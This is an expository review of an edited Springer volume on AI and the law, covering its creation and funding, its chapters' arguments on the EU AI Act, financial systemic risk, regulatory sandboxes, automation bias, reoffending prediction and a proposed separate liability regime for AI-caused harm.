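# Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and the Law (Springer, 2024), co-edited by Henrique Sousa Antunes

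## How the book was made, what it contains and how it was received

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and the Law* is a book of 23 chapters in which computer scientists, ethicists and lawyers examine what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, what harm it may cause, and how the law, above all European law, should respond. Springer published it as volume 58 of its Law, Governance and Technology Series, with a 2024 copyright date. Five of its six editors teach law: Henrique Sousa Antunes, Elsa Vaz de Sequeira, Luís Barreto Xavier, Clara Martins Pereira and Pedro Miguel Freitas. The sixth, Arlindo L. Oliveira, is a computer scientist. The open-access book is free to download, and its Creative Commons licence allows copying and adaptation with credit. OAPEN, an online library of open-access books, lists it at 456 pages.

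Antunes, whose name comes first on the title page, co-signed the preface but wrote no chapter or part introduction. His five fellow editors each wrote or co-wrote a chapter, and three of them (Oliveira, Martins Pereira and Barreto Xavier) also each introduced one part of the book. In a paper for a different book, Antunes set out his own position on who should pay when AI causes harm. "Liability for AI Driven Systems", the chapter on that question in this volume, presents the argument of Ana Taveira da Fonseca, Elsa Vaz de Sequeira and Luís Barreto Xavier, though it cites a 2020 paper by Antunes.

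### The research group and its donors

The book grew out of "Law and Artificial Intelligence", a research group at Universidade Católica Portuguesa's Católica Research Centre for the Future of Law in Lisbon. Antunes and Oliveira led the group, whose members came from law, computer science, neuroscience and ethics. Antunes teaches private law, including the law of obligations and European consumer law, and was dean of Católica's Lisbon law school from 2011 to 2013. Oliveira is a computer scientist at Instituto Superior Técnico, the University of Lisbon's engineering school, and a former president of the school. In the 2022 preface, Antunes and colleagues write that the group's discussions began five years earlier, around 2017. Work on the book began later. Católica's research portal dates the project from January 2019 to December 2021 and lists all six editors as coordinators.

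Some contributors belonged to the group, some were established researchers whom the editors invited, and others answered a public call for articles and went through peer review. The editors do not say in the preface which chapters came by which route, but the portal lists at least two as peer-reviewed, the liability chapter and one on predicting reoffending. Of the book's fifty contributors, about two thirds work in Portugal and the rest in Brazil, the United States, Britain, Belgium, Switzerland, Italy, Austria and South Africa.

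A crowdfunding scheme for legal research at the university, the Plataforma de Apoio à Investigação em Direito na Católica (PAIDC), helped to pay for the research and the open-access publication. Maria da Glória Garcia, a former dean of the law faculty and former rector of the university, led the creation of the scheme. In the preface, the editors thank ten law firms, including Cuatrecasas, Garrigues, PLMJ and the Portuguese arms of CMS and DLA Piper, and eighteen individuals, all current or former professors and alumni of the Lisbon law school.

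Donors and authors overlap a little. Barreto Xavier, who gave money as an individual, is "of counsel" (a lawyer with a standing tie to a firm, but not a partner) at Abreu Advogados, one of the ten donor firms. Beatriz Ribeiro, who co-wrote a chapter on whether an AI system could be a legal person, works at Vieira de Almeida, another of the ten. Firms of this kind advise the companies that new liability rules would bind, so the connection may matter to readers. It does not seem to have biased the liability chapter towards defendants, since Barreto Xavier and his co-authors favour letting an injured person claim full compensation from any one of several careless parties behind an AI system.

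### What the three parts contain

Part I, "Scientific, Technological and Societal Achievements in Artificial Intelligence", has five chapters and is for readers without technical training. Oliveira explains its purpose in the introduction, where he writes that many analyses of AI's consequences go wrong because their authors ignore simple facts about how the technology works. He and Mário Figueiredo open with a history of AI and an account of machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The other four chapters cover language technology in legal work (summarising and retrieving documents, predicting the outcome of cases), recommendation systems, health data, and computer security, with internet censorship as a worked example.

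The history chapter is more relevant to the law than its title suggests. Oliveira and Figueiredo spend several pages on objections to the idea that machines could think, which the mathematician Alan Turing collected and answered in 1950. One goes back to Ada Lovelace, who argued in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could never create anything new because it would only perform the operations programmed into it. Turing replied that the instructions might be complex enough to lead the machine to something new. The lawyers in Part III address a related legal problem, which is that a court will find it hard to call a system's makers careless if they could not foresee how it would behave.

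Part II, "Ethical and Legal Challenges in Artificial Intelligence", has seven chapters. Martins Pereira introduces it as a step back from the newest technology to much older ethical and legal debates, which the authors reopen with AI in mind. The first four chapters cover ethical principles for governing AI, robots that work alongside people, recommendation systems again (this time for their effects on privacy and discrimination), and legal personhood, the status that lets a company hold rights and duties in its own name. Ribeiro and her three co-authors would grant that status to any entity able to monitor and control its own thinking, which they say AI cannot yet do. The last three chapters, on medicine, discuss AI in health decisions generally, an imagined "Autonomous AI Physician", and what a patient can meaningfully consent to when nobody can explain an algorithm's advice.

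Part III, "The Law, Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence", is the longest, with eleven chapters. Its purpose, in Barreto Xavier's description, is to discuss how law brings AI into line and how present and future rules might deal with its risks. Nearly half of it is about courts and criminal justice:

- AI that reasons about what would have happened had things gone differently
- judges' tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it
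- software that predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend
- deepfakes (fabricated images, video or sound that look or sound real) in criminal justice
- AI in the EU's electronic justice systems

Two chapters are about liability, one for AI systems in general and one for computer-generated text under Swiss law. In one of the remaining four, Ugo Pagallo criticizes some popular slogans about EU digital law. The other three cover pricing algorithms and antitrust, AI as a danger to financial stability, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision.

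The coverage is uneven because the editors wanted breadth. Four chapters across the first two parts deal with health, but judging by the titles, no chapter in the book deals with copyright or employment.

### Legal terms and the three EU instruments

A few terms are central to the liability debate, and one hypothetical accident, in which a delivery robot knocks down a passer-by, is enough to explain them.

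The passer-by has no contract with the company that runs the robot, so any duty to pay compensation is a matter of *non-contractual liability*, which lawyers also call tort or civil liability. Under *fault-based liability*, the company pays only if it acted intentionally or carelessly, for instance by sending the robot out with a sensor it knew to be broken. Antunes calls this subjective liability, a phrase that also heads a section of the liability chapter. Similarly, a physician who negligently follows a flawed AI recommendation can face a malpractice suit, just as if the physician had misread a diagnostic test (Iong, 2026, *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*). Under *strict liability*, the company pays even if it took every care. National laws often hold the owners of animals and motor vehicles strictly liable, on the ground that whoever controls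 or profits from a source of danger should bear its costs.

The *burden of proof* decides who loses when the facts stay unclear. It normally lies with the injured person. If nobody can tell why the robot swerved, the passer-by cannot show that the company was careless, and a fault-based claim fails. Fonseca and her co-authors think this usually happens with AI, because the victim does not know how the damage came about, the system may be opaque, and many people helped build, train and run it. A *rebuttable presumption* shifts the burden. The court presumes that the company was careless unless the company proves otherwise, for example with maintenance records. Liability still depends on fault, but the company now loses if the facts stay unclear.

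An EU *regulation*, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, applies as it stands in every member state. A *directive* sets a result that each state must reach through its own statutes, so a Portuguese court applies the 1985 rules on defective products through a Portuguese law. Directives therefore leave more room for national differences than regulations do.

Three EU instruments recur throughout. The AI Act, a regulation that the European Commission proposed in April 2021, sets conditions for placing AI on the EU market. It imposes detailed duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, which EU law subjects to special requirements because of the danger they pose to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Product Liability Directive of 1985 makes producers strictly liable for defective products. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a replacement that expressly covered software,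 which led to a new directive in 2024. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on the same day as that replacement, to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but later withdrew it, according to *Strict Liability*, a law-firm note on Inside Privacy.

The AI Act sets out what providers must do before a system goes on sale, while the two liability instruments concern compensation for people the system then injures. Fonseca and her co-authors point out that the 2021 draft of the Act did not deal with compensation.

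### Why the dates do not match

The editors signed the preface on 30 May 2022, but some chapters cover later events. Fonseca and her co-authors discuss both of the Commission's liability proposals, which were published on 28 September 2022, and Oliveira and Figueiredo write about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022.

The explanation is that production took a long time, and some authors revised their texts while the preface stayed as it was. Much of the writing seems to date from 2021. The latest access date for a web page is December 2021 in the chapter on computer security and October 2021 in the chapter on medical opacity. An entry in Durham University's repository, deposited on 30 September 2022, still lists the whole book as a manuscript submitted to Springer, under the working title *Artificial Intelligence, Law and Beyond*. The book was published more than a year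 later, in December 2023 according to the repository of the Instituto Superior Miguel Torga, a Portuguese college. The German bookseller WOM dates the paperback to 27 December 2023, a few days before the start of 2024, the year on the copyright page.

Not all contributors revised their chapters to the same extent. Pagallo still counts the Digital Services Act among current EU "initiatives and proposals", although the EU adopted it in October 2022. The liability chapter mentions the AI Liability Directive in "a final note" to a section that is otherwise based on a 2019 expert report and a 2020 resolution of the European Parliament. The note looks like a late addition, which means the core of the chapter's reasoning predates the proposals it mentions.

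No author could work from the final AI Act, which is dated 13 June 2024 and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 (Ahern, 2025, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*), about half a year after the book. Contributors who write of the AI Act mean the 2021 proposal, which Barreto Xavier calls the "draft AI Act" throughout the introduction to Part III. Readers who want to rely on their account of a particular article need to check it against the adopted text, though the contributors' more general arguments depend less on the wording. The liability chapter brings in two drafts at the last moment, one of which became law in an amended form while the other was never adopted.

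### Reception

The book appears to have received no published reviews. Réseau Multipol, a French-language academic blog, reprinted the publisher's description in February 2024, and the College of Europe, a postgraduate institute for European studies, lists the e-book with the same text.

Citations are a better sign of use. The university's portal lists eight for the liability chapter in Scopus, a large database of scholarly literature, which is a modest but not negligible number for one chapter in an edited collection. Scopus tends to miss books and journals in national languages, where much writing on liability law appears. The count also does not show whether later writers discussed the chapter's argument or only cited it in a footnote.

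The same portal shows 126 downloads for the liability chapter and 134 for Pedro Garcia Marques's chapter on predicting reoffending, for which it lists no citation count. These figures include only downloads from the university, not from Springer or OAPEN, so they probably understate the readership considerably.

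## What the book argues about regulation, data and fundamental rights

The book's chapters on regulation mostly criticize the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, and two of them object to its definition of a high-risk AI system. EU lawmakers have since revised the proposal, adopted it and amended the resulting Act, so some of the criticisms remain more relevant than others.

### The AI Act as adopted and amended

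The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sorts AI by how dangerous its use is. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device, or if its use appears in Annex III, which covers areas including biometrics, credit, policing and the courts. Most other systems face few duties or none. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, but the final text does.

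The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 (Euronews, 2025). The member states gave their final approval on 29 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Timeline*). The resulting amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. According to its preamble, the duties were delayed because the technical standards companies need in order to comply and the national authorities meant to supervise them were both late.

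The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now sets out these dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
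| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox running |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

As of December 2026, then, the high-risk duties bind nobody yet.

### Four slogans about EU digital law

Ugo Pagallo, a law professor at the University of Turin, thinks four popular phrases about EU digital law lead people to overlook its unsolved problems, though he grants that each has some merit.

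Pagallo argues that the EU has only the powers its member states gave it by treaty, whereas a federal state like the US has constitutional powers of its own. The term "digital sovereignty" obscures this difference by suggesting that the EU rules over data and technology as a federal state would. The term also implies that it is settled who has the last word when the EU and a member state disagree, although German constitutional judges have been raising that question since the 1970s. The working compromise is subsidiarity, the rule that outside its exclusive powers the EU acts only where it can achieve an aim better than its member states can.

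"Digital constitutionalism" is the idea that the EU has moved from a market view of technology to one based on rights, such as the right to have personal data erased. Pagallo objects that constitutions traditionally protect people from the police, prosecutors and secret services, and the EU has little power in that area. He gives the example of Italy, where searching someone's body requires both a statute and a court's authorisation. In criminal proceedings, however, the prosecutor alone holds most powers over a suspect's data, and Italy's highest courts consider this compatible with EU law. The adopted AI Act partly supports his argument, since Article 2 exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. But it also restricts several police uses of AI, so EU law now reaches further into law enforcement than his argument suggests.

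The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules abroad the "Brussels effect". It happens because a multinational finds it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to run a different system for each market. Pagallo accepts that EU data protection law is a model for other countries, but he thinks the phrase exaggerates how far the EU acts alone. The EU has a mutual recognition agreement on data protection with Japan, for example, and much of its technology law leaves companies and standards bodies to work out the details.

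His fourth target, "human-centric AI", has the most practical consequences. Under the 2021 proposal, environmental damage did not make an AI system high-risk unless it also threatened health, safety or fundamental rights, and the Commission left sustainability to voluntary codes of conduct. Pagallo blames the human-centric outlook for this and prefers an "onto-centric" one, in which the natural world also has moral standing. He suggests measuring the energy use, carbon emissions and electronic waste of AI systems, and perhaps making this compulsory for every high-risk system.

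To show the scale of the problem, he cites an estimate that information and communication technology could use up to 20% of the world's electricity by 2030, up from about 1% at the time. The comparison probably overstates the growth, because 1% is roughly the usual figure for data centres alone, not the whole sector.

It is also doubtful that the slogan caused the gap. The 2019 ethics guidelines from the Commission's expert group use "human-centric" throughout and still list environmental well-being among the requirements for trustworthy AI, as Pagallo himself notes. The Commission could have kept the phrase and included an environmental duty in the proposal.

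### Harms outside the high-risk category

Lawmakers partly addressed Pagallo's complaint about the environment. Article 1 of the adopted Act lists the environment among the things the law should protect, and developers of general-purpose models must document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. But environmental damage alone still does not make a system high-risk, the codes of conduct remain voluntary, and the 2026 amendment added no environmental duty.

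Anat Keller, Clara Martins Pereira and Martinho Lucas Pires object to the same definition on behalf of the financial system. They are concerned with systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one firm, or a mistake that many firms share, spreads until the whole system is in difficulty. Keller and colleagues describe several ways in which AI could make this worse:

- Banks buy AI from a handful of suppliers, mainly the American technology giants and their Chinese counterparts. If one supplier fails, many banks lose the same service at once and may have no substitute.
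- Banks that use similar models trained on similar data will tend to make the same decisions at the same time. The authors compare this with the years before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, when international capital rules relied heavily on a few credit rating agencies whose models were wrong.
- A model's decisions produce new data, which then go into updating the model, so an error can feed on itself.
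- Most of the AI systems in finance have never been through a crisis. Retraining them for one is expensive, so firms are likely to put it off.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the chapter has little evidence of how large their effects are. Its figures are mostly about adoption. Across five markets including Britain and the United States, the average adoption rate of financial technology rose from 16% in 2015 to 60% in 2019, according to a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young. Much about the real extent of the risk is unknown, by the chapter's own account.

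Keller and colleagues' legal argument is stronger. The 2021 proposal told the Commission to consider whether a system could harm "a plurality of persons" when adding to the high-risk list. They point out that this is different from a financial crisis, in which one firm's losses cause the next firm's. A faulty credit-scoring system that wrongs a million applicants harms each of them separately. Credit scoring of individuals was the only financial use on the Commission's list, and it was included because of discrimination.

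They then consider two excuses for the omission. The first is that existing rules already cover the risk. EU law does regulate algorithmic trading, but the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, had said that technology-driven systemic risk needed more work. The second is that this risk matters less than those on the list, which is hard to maintain after the 2008 financial crisis.

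Still, as the authors acknowledge, the AI Act may be the wrong place to deal with this risk. The Act requires providers to check each system separately before it goes on sale. A trading model can pass every check and still be dangerous because forty other banks use something similar, and only a supervisor who sees all the banks together could notice. The authors also worry that uniform requirements will make AI systems more alike and so add to systemic risk. That worry is hard to reconcile with their call for a broader definition of high risk, which would apply the same requirements to more systems.

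The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has closed part of the gap. The chapter does not discuss it, although the EU adopted it in December 2022. Since January 2025, the act has let European financial supervisors oversee technology suppliers that banks critically depend on. This helps with the first danger listed above but does little about banks that all make the same mistake.

The final AI Act added the pricing of life and health insurance to Annex III, again to protect individual customers. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. A failure in a model that many banks share might qualify, but the duties would still fall on the model's developer, and the Act does not require anyone to calculate the banks' combined exposure.

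Even the protection for borrowers has been delayed until December 2027. When the Commission proposed its package of changes, Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch told Euronews that someone could be refused a loan because of a biased model, without their knowledge or consent.

### What regulatory sandboxes can teach

Katerina Yordanova and Natalie Bertels, of KU Leuven in Belgium, start from another weakness of legislation, its slowness. Lawmakers write rules for a technology they do not yet understand, and by the time the rules apply, the technology has changed. A regulatory sandbox is meant to help with both problems. It is a supervised trial in which a company tests a product for a limited time with a limited number of customers. The company learns what the law requires, and the regulator learns how the product works.

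The idea of a sandbox comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) developed the first one out of a programme it began in 2014, and by the end of 2020 the World Bank counted 73 sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions. As Yordanova and Bertels describe the usual procedure, a company must first show that its product is genuinely new, that consumers would benefit and that it needs a test. A case officer then agrees the limits of the trial with the company, including how customers will get compensation if something goes wrong. The two stay in contact during the test, and the company submits a final report. One company in the FCA's fifth group tested an AI system for scoring small businesses that apply for loans.

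There is less evidence that regulatory sandboxes work than their number suggests. The good results and few failed tests cited in the chapter come from a 2017 report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on its own scheme. The FCA also chose the participants, and companies that could pass its selection process may well have succeeded without the sandbox.

Earlier sandboxes are more informative about what goes wrong. Trials can be too small to show how a product will affect the wider public, and companies may stay away because they fear exposing trade secrets. AI adds further difficulties. One product may involve both a banking regulator and a data protection authority, which have little practice working together. A system that keeps learning may also stop complying with the law a few months after it leaves the sandbox.

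Yordanova and Bertels mainly object that the 2021 proposal gave companies little reason to join. Financial regulators can attract companies by relaxing some rules during the test, but a national regulator cannot waive EU law. The proposal's one exception let companies reuse personal data collected for other purposes, but only for projects of substantial public interest, in an isolated environment, with deletion afterwards and several further conditions. Yordanova and Bertels think the burden of these conditions outweighs the benefit.

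But more generous waivers would presumably weaken protections for the people in a trial, who are real customers or patients. A regulator who has spent months helping a company through a test may also be slow to act against it later.

Under Article 57 of the adopted Act, companies that keep to the agreed sandbox plan and follow the regulator's guidance in good faith face no administrative fines for breaching the Act, but they remain liable for damage they cause to others. The Act also requires member states to set up sandboxes, which the proposal had left optional, and lists regulatory learning among the sandboxes' aims, which the authors had found missing. Providers of high-risk systems must keep monitoring them after sale, which partly addresses the problem of systems that change.

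The 2026 amendment addresses the coordination problem more directly. It requires national authorities to involve data protection authorities and other relevant regulators in supervising a sandbox, and the Commission to set common rules for running sandboxes. The Commission's AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. But the amendment gave member states an extra year, until August 2027, to get their own sandboxes running.

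### Values in the design of recommender systems

Recommender systems, the software that picks which posts, films or products a user sees, reach most people who go online. Magrani and Guedes discuss five kinds of harm from them: opacity, discrimination, privacy violations, loss of personal autonomy, and polarization and manipulation in democratic politics. They also argue that ordinary legal remedies work poorly because trade secrecy hides how a system works, the technology keeps changing, and people find it hard to use their data rights in practice.

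They propose acting earlier, by building legal and ethical values into a system's design and default settings. For example, a video service might leave a person's viewing history out of its recommendations unless that person opts in. They combine this with human rights impact assessments, explainable AI, codes of conduct and digital education, and treat these practices as a complement to legislation.

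Protecting privacy can conflict with ensuring equal treatment. To find out whether a system treats an ethnic minority worse, its developer usually needs to know who belongs to that minority, but a system designed around privacy would not collect that information. The 2026 amendment addresses this conflict in a new Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers of AI systems in general, not only providers of high-risk ones, process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must not pass the sensitive data on and must delete it afterwards. Outside the high-risk category, however, the article does not require anyone to look for bias.

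A second difficulty is that platforms earn money from attention, so a company asked to design for autonomy has a reason to do it badly, and a voluntary code is unlikely to change that. The European Parliament wanted to put the recommender systems of very large social media platforms on the AI Act's high-risk list, but negotiators dropped the proposal. The main rules for these systems are in the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, submit to audits and offer at least one feed not based on profiling the user. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office alone enforces the AI Act for AI built into these platforms, starting from the risk assessments they already produce.

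Digital education has fared worse. The Act's literacy duty covers a company's staff and others who run AI for it, not the public. Lawmakers weakened the duty in 2026, so companies must now support the development of AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Judges and predictions of reoffending

Much of EU law on automated decisions relies on a human having the final say. Willem Gravett explains why this may not be enough in a courtroom. He examines the "technology effect", which is excessive optimism about decisions that involve technology, and "automation bias", which is judges' readiness to accept an automated recommendation unchecked. If judges behave this way, they can end up simply approving automated recommendations even where the law requires a human decision.

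Judges without software have biases too, so a tool that they trust somewhat too much could still improve their decisions if it is better than they are. But a judge who never checks its recommendations will not find out whether it is better, and checking all of them uses up the time the software was supposed to save.

The adopted Act mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual. Annex III covers AI that helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. The requirement is sensible but probably weak, because people who know about a bias often still have it.

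Pedro Garcia Marques examines software that predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend, when a court uses the prediction to set the penalty. This is the use of AI where over-reliance could do the most damage. Garcia Marques considers the software's possibilities and limits and compares it with human assessment.

A hypothetical example shows one limit of such tools. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 convicted people will reoffend, and that a tool correctly classifies 70% of them and 70% of the others. It will flag 210 people who go on to reoffend and 210 who do not. Although the tool is right 70% of the time, half of the people it flags would get a harsher sentence for a crime they were not going to commit.

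A defender of such tools can fairly reply that judges already make such predictions, for instance when deciding whether to suspend a sentence, and that nobody counts their mistakes, whereas software's error rate can be measured and compared. That is a good argument for testing the tools but a less convincing one for using them in sentencing, since a defendant can dispute a judge's stated reasons but can do little about a score based on how other people behaved.

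Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. A tool that also considers a defendant's actual offences probably escapes the ban. It would normally count as high-risk instead, either as a law enforcement tool or as an aid to judges, with duties that start in December 2027. For systems already on the market by then, the duties apply only if the design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A court that buys a risk-assessment tool next year could therefore use it for almost three years before the high-risk rules apply to it.

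## The book's case for a separate liability regime for AI

Fonseca, Vaz de Sequeira and Barreto Xavier conclude in their chapter, "Liability for AI Driven Systems", that harm caused by AI needs its own liability rules. They ask who should pay when several people were careless and nobody can tell whose act caused the damage, who should pay when nobody was careless, and what should excuse a defendant. They wrote before the EU replaced its 1985 directive on defective products with one that addresses some of their criticisms.

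### Several careless parties and one unknown cause

Suppose the developer of a delivery robot trained it on poor data, a contractor made an error in a software update, and the delivery company skipped an inspection. Any of these mistakes could have made the robot swerve into a passer-by, and the records do not show which one did. Lawyers call this alternative causation. The passer-by would normally have to prove that a particular defendant's carelessness caused the injury, which is impossible here for any of the three.

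Fonseca and her co-authors set out three possible answers. A court could hold nobody liable, because nobody has proved the cause. It could make each party pay a share. Or it could impose joint and several liability, which makes each party liable for the whole amount and lets whoever pays recover the others' shares from them. If the injury costs €90,000 and the contractor is bankrupt, the passer-by gets nothing under the first rule, €60,000 under equal shares, and the full €90,000 under the third, with the developer and the delivery company covering the contractor's share.

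The authors choose joint and several liability. They argue that letting everyone off would favour people who broke the rules over the person they may have hurt. Dividing liability into shares would force the victim to find and sue every participant, perhaps in several countries, although the participants can find one another more easily. The authors also want courts to presume that each careless act could have caused the whole injury, since victims cannot be expected to know how the system works. A defendant could still avoid liability by proving that its act did not cause the damage or that someone else's did.

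The problem of proving which of several possible causes led to an injury is older than AI. In one of the chapter's examples, two people who do not know each other shoot at a third, and nobody can tell whose shot was fatal. In another, a patient may have caught HIV from a contaminated transfusion or from a sexual partner. Some lawyers would limit joint liability to people who acted close together in time and place, or who knew of each other. The authors reject these limits because the people who program, train, update and use an AI system rarely work side by side.

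Under their rule, some defendants will pay for damage they did not cause. The authors accept this because each defendant did something wrongful and dangerous. But a company that missed one inspection could have to pay for a bankrupt developer's much worse mistake. The rule may also help fewer victims than it seems to, because a victim must still prove that each defendant was careless, which the authors themselves think is usually impossible with AI.

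The European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies also recommended joint and several liability in its 2019 report. If one party's act was more likely than the others to have caused the damage, the group would put the burden of proof on that party. More generally, it would make causation easier to prove depending on factors such as how likely the technology was to have contributed and how well its workings could be traced afterwards. Anyone who broke a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred would take on the burden of proof.

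### Strict liability for creators and users

If a robot swerves and injures a passer-by even though everyone took care, the passer-by can recover damages only under strict liability. The book considers whether courts could use the existing rules on products, animals or motor vehicles, and finds that none of them covers every victim.

The 1985 Product Liability Directive covers producers but not the owners or users of AI systems. It defines products as movable things, so it is doubtful that it applies to an algorithm or a dataset. It also covers only defects present when the product went on the market, although AI systems often go wrong much later. The book's most basic objection is that AI usually causes harm through its autonomy, without any defect.

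AI can be compared to animals because both are unpredictable, but the rules on animals place liability on whoever keeps the animal for their own benefit. Applied to AI, these rules would exempt the system's creator and anyone who used the system on another person's behalf. Motor vehicle rules could apply directly to self-driving cars, though it is questionable whether anyone is "driving" a fully automated one. These rules would also exempt the people who designed the software.

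The authors want both creators and users to be liable. Creators are best placed to control the danger, and they profit by selling the system. Users, such as a hospital with a surgical robot, benefit from the system and decide when to use it. Creators should pay for damage caused by the system itself, and users should pay for damage caused by a decision to use it in the wrong circumstances. If both contributed to the damage, or their contributions can't be separated, liability should be joint and several.

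EU bodies had proposed narrower regimes. The Expert Group recommended strict liability for operators, but only for technology that is used in non-private environments and typically causes significant harm. It distinguished frontend operators, who mainly decide on the use of the technology and benefit from it, from backend operators, who continuously define its features and provide essential support. Where there are both, the Group said that the one with more control over the risk should be strictly liable. In a draft regulation attached to a resolution of October 2020, the European Parliament limited strict liability to a list of high-risk systems and proposed fault-based liability, with a rebuttable presumption of fault, for the rest.

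Such limits are meant to protect innovation, since developers who have to pay for every accident may stop developing useful systems. Fonseca and her co-authors reply with the case of a patient seriously injured in a medical procedure that uses AI. On their reading, the Expert Group's limits would exclude this patient, because a medical procedure exposes few people to the danger. They find it inconceivable that the patient should get nothing, since technological progress is unlikely to be worth more than a person's life. They add that developers who never pay for accidents have less reason to make their systems safer.

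The reply is a good argument for compensating the patient, but it does not show that the developer or the hospital should pay. Insurance or a compensation fund could pay instead. The authors accept that either could help, provided the patient can claim by proving the damage and its cause, without first having to establish liability.

Unlimited strict liability could also discourage hospitals from using safer technology. Suppose that careful surgeons seriously injure 5 patients in 1,000 and a surgical robot injures 3. If a hospital is liable for its surgeons only when they are careless, it pays nothing for the 5 injuries, but it would pay for all 3 caused by the robot. It might then keep the more dangerous method because it is cheaper. Lawmakers could avoid this by treating both kinds of injury alike, but that would mean changing medical liability as a whole. The authors argue for a separate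 regime but do not draft one or discuss this difficulty.

### Earthquakes, storms and hackers

Some defences, such as natural disaster, do not depend on how careful the defendant was. The authors compare two accidents involving a surgical robot. In one, an earthquake topples the robot onto a patient. In the other, a severe storm cuts the robot's connection during an operation, and the patient is injured.

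The authors would excuse a strictly liable defendant only in the earthquake case. Any heavy equipment in the operating room could have fallen on the patient, so the accident had nothing to do with AI. Losing a connection, however, is a typical danger of AI systems, even when the cause is exceptional. The Parliament's 2020 draft would have excused the operator in both cases, because it accepted *force majeure* (an extraordinary event outside anyone's control) as a defence even when the danger was typical of AI.

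This distinction makes sense, but it depends on how the earthquake caused the injury rather than on the earthquake itself. If the earthquake had cut the network cable instead of toppling the robot, the defendant would presumably have to pay. The authors admit that the test is vague and that courts will face harder cases than these two.

Third parties can also interfere with a system. The chapter gives examples such as hackers, someone who carelessly disconnects a robot's power supply, and children who hijack a delivery drone. Under a presumption of fault, a defendant normally escapes liability by proving that a third party alone caused the damage, unless reasonable care would have prevented the interference. Strict liability regimes differ on whether third-party interference is a defence, and the authors count this as another reason for a separate regime.

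Under Article 8(3) of the Parliament's draft, the operator would have to pay if the person who interfered with the system could not be found or could not pay, even though the Parliament described these rules as fault-based. Hackers are often hard to trace, so the provision would have mattered in practice. Citing a 2020 paper by Henrique Sousa Antunes, the authors question whether this is fault-based liability at all. An operator who has proved that it took every reasonable precaution and still has to pay is in effect strictly liable.

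The authors think a victim's own fault should normally reduce the compensation, and exclude it only if the victim was the sole cause of the harm. Portuguese law is harsher. Under Article 570(2) of the Civil Code, a careless victim generally gets nothing when the defendant's liability rests only on a presumption of fault. A presumption meant to help people injured by AI could therefore leave some victims in Portugal with no compensation.

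### Chapters on text generators, AI physicians and legal personhood

Three other chapters in the volume deal with related questions. In the one directly after the liability chapter, Marcel Lanz, a Swiss attorney, and Stefan Mijic of ETH Zurich examine the risks of text generators under Swiss civil liability law. Switzerland is outside the EU, so EU directives do not bind its courts. Fonseca and her co-authors mostly discuss robots, drones and vehicles, which injure people physically, whereas a false text can ruin someone's reputation or lead a reader into a bad investment.

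Mindy Nunez Duffourc, of New York University's law school, and Dominick Giovanniello, of the American hospital group Northwell Health, write about an AI that practises medicine by itself. Such a system would remove the most obvious defendant, the physician who negligently follows bad AI advice. The patient would instead need a claim against the hospital or the manufacturer, and the problems of proof that Fonseca and her co-authors describe would arise in almost every case.

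An AI system with legal personhood could in principle be sued. Beatriz Ribeiro and her co-authors require a system to be capable of self-monitoring, which they call metacognition, to have this status. Even a system that met this requirement could not compensate anyone unless it had money or insurance. For now, claimants would have to sue the creators and users, the people Fonseca and her co-authors have in mind.

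### What the 2024 directive fixes

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules. The book's liability chapter welcomes some of the changes in the Commission's 2022 proposal for the directive.

Software is now a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The position of a company that only supplies training data is less clear. Components can be intangible and so might include data, but the preamble excludes mere information from the definition of a product.

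The 2024 directive also extends liability beyond the sale. A manufacturer can still argue that a defect arose later, but that defence no longer works if the defect comes from software under its control or from a missing safety update. The manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. If a delivery robot becomes dangerous six months after the sale because of what it has learned, its manufacturer will usually remain liable.

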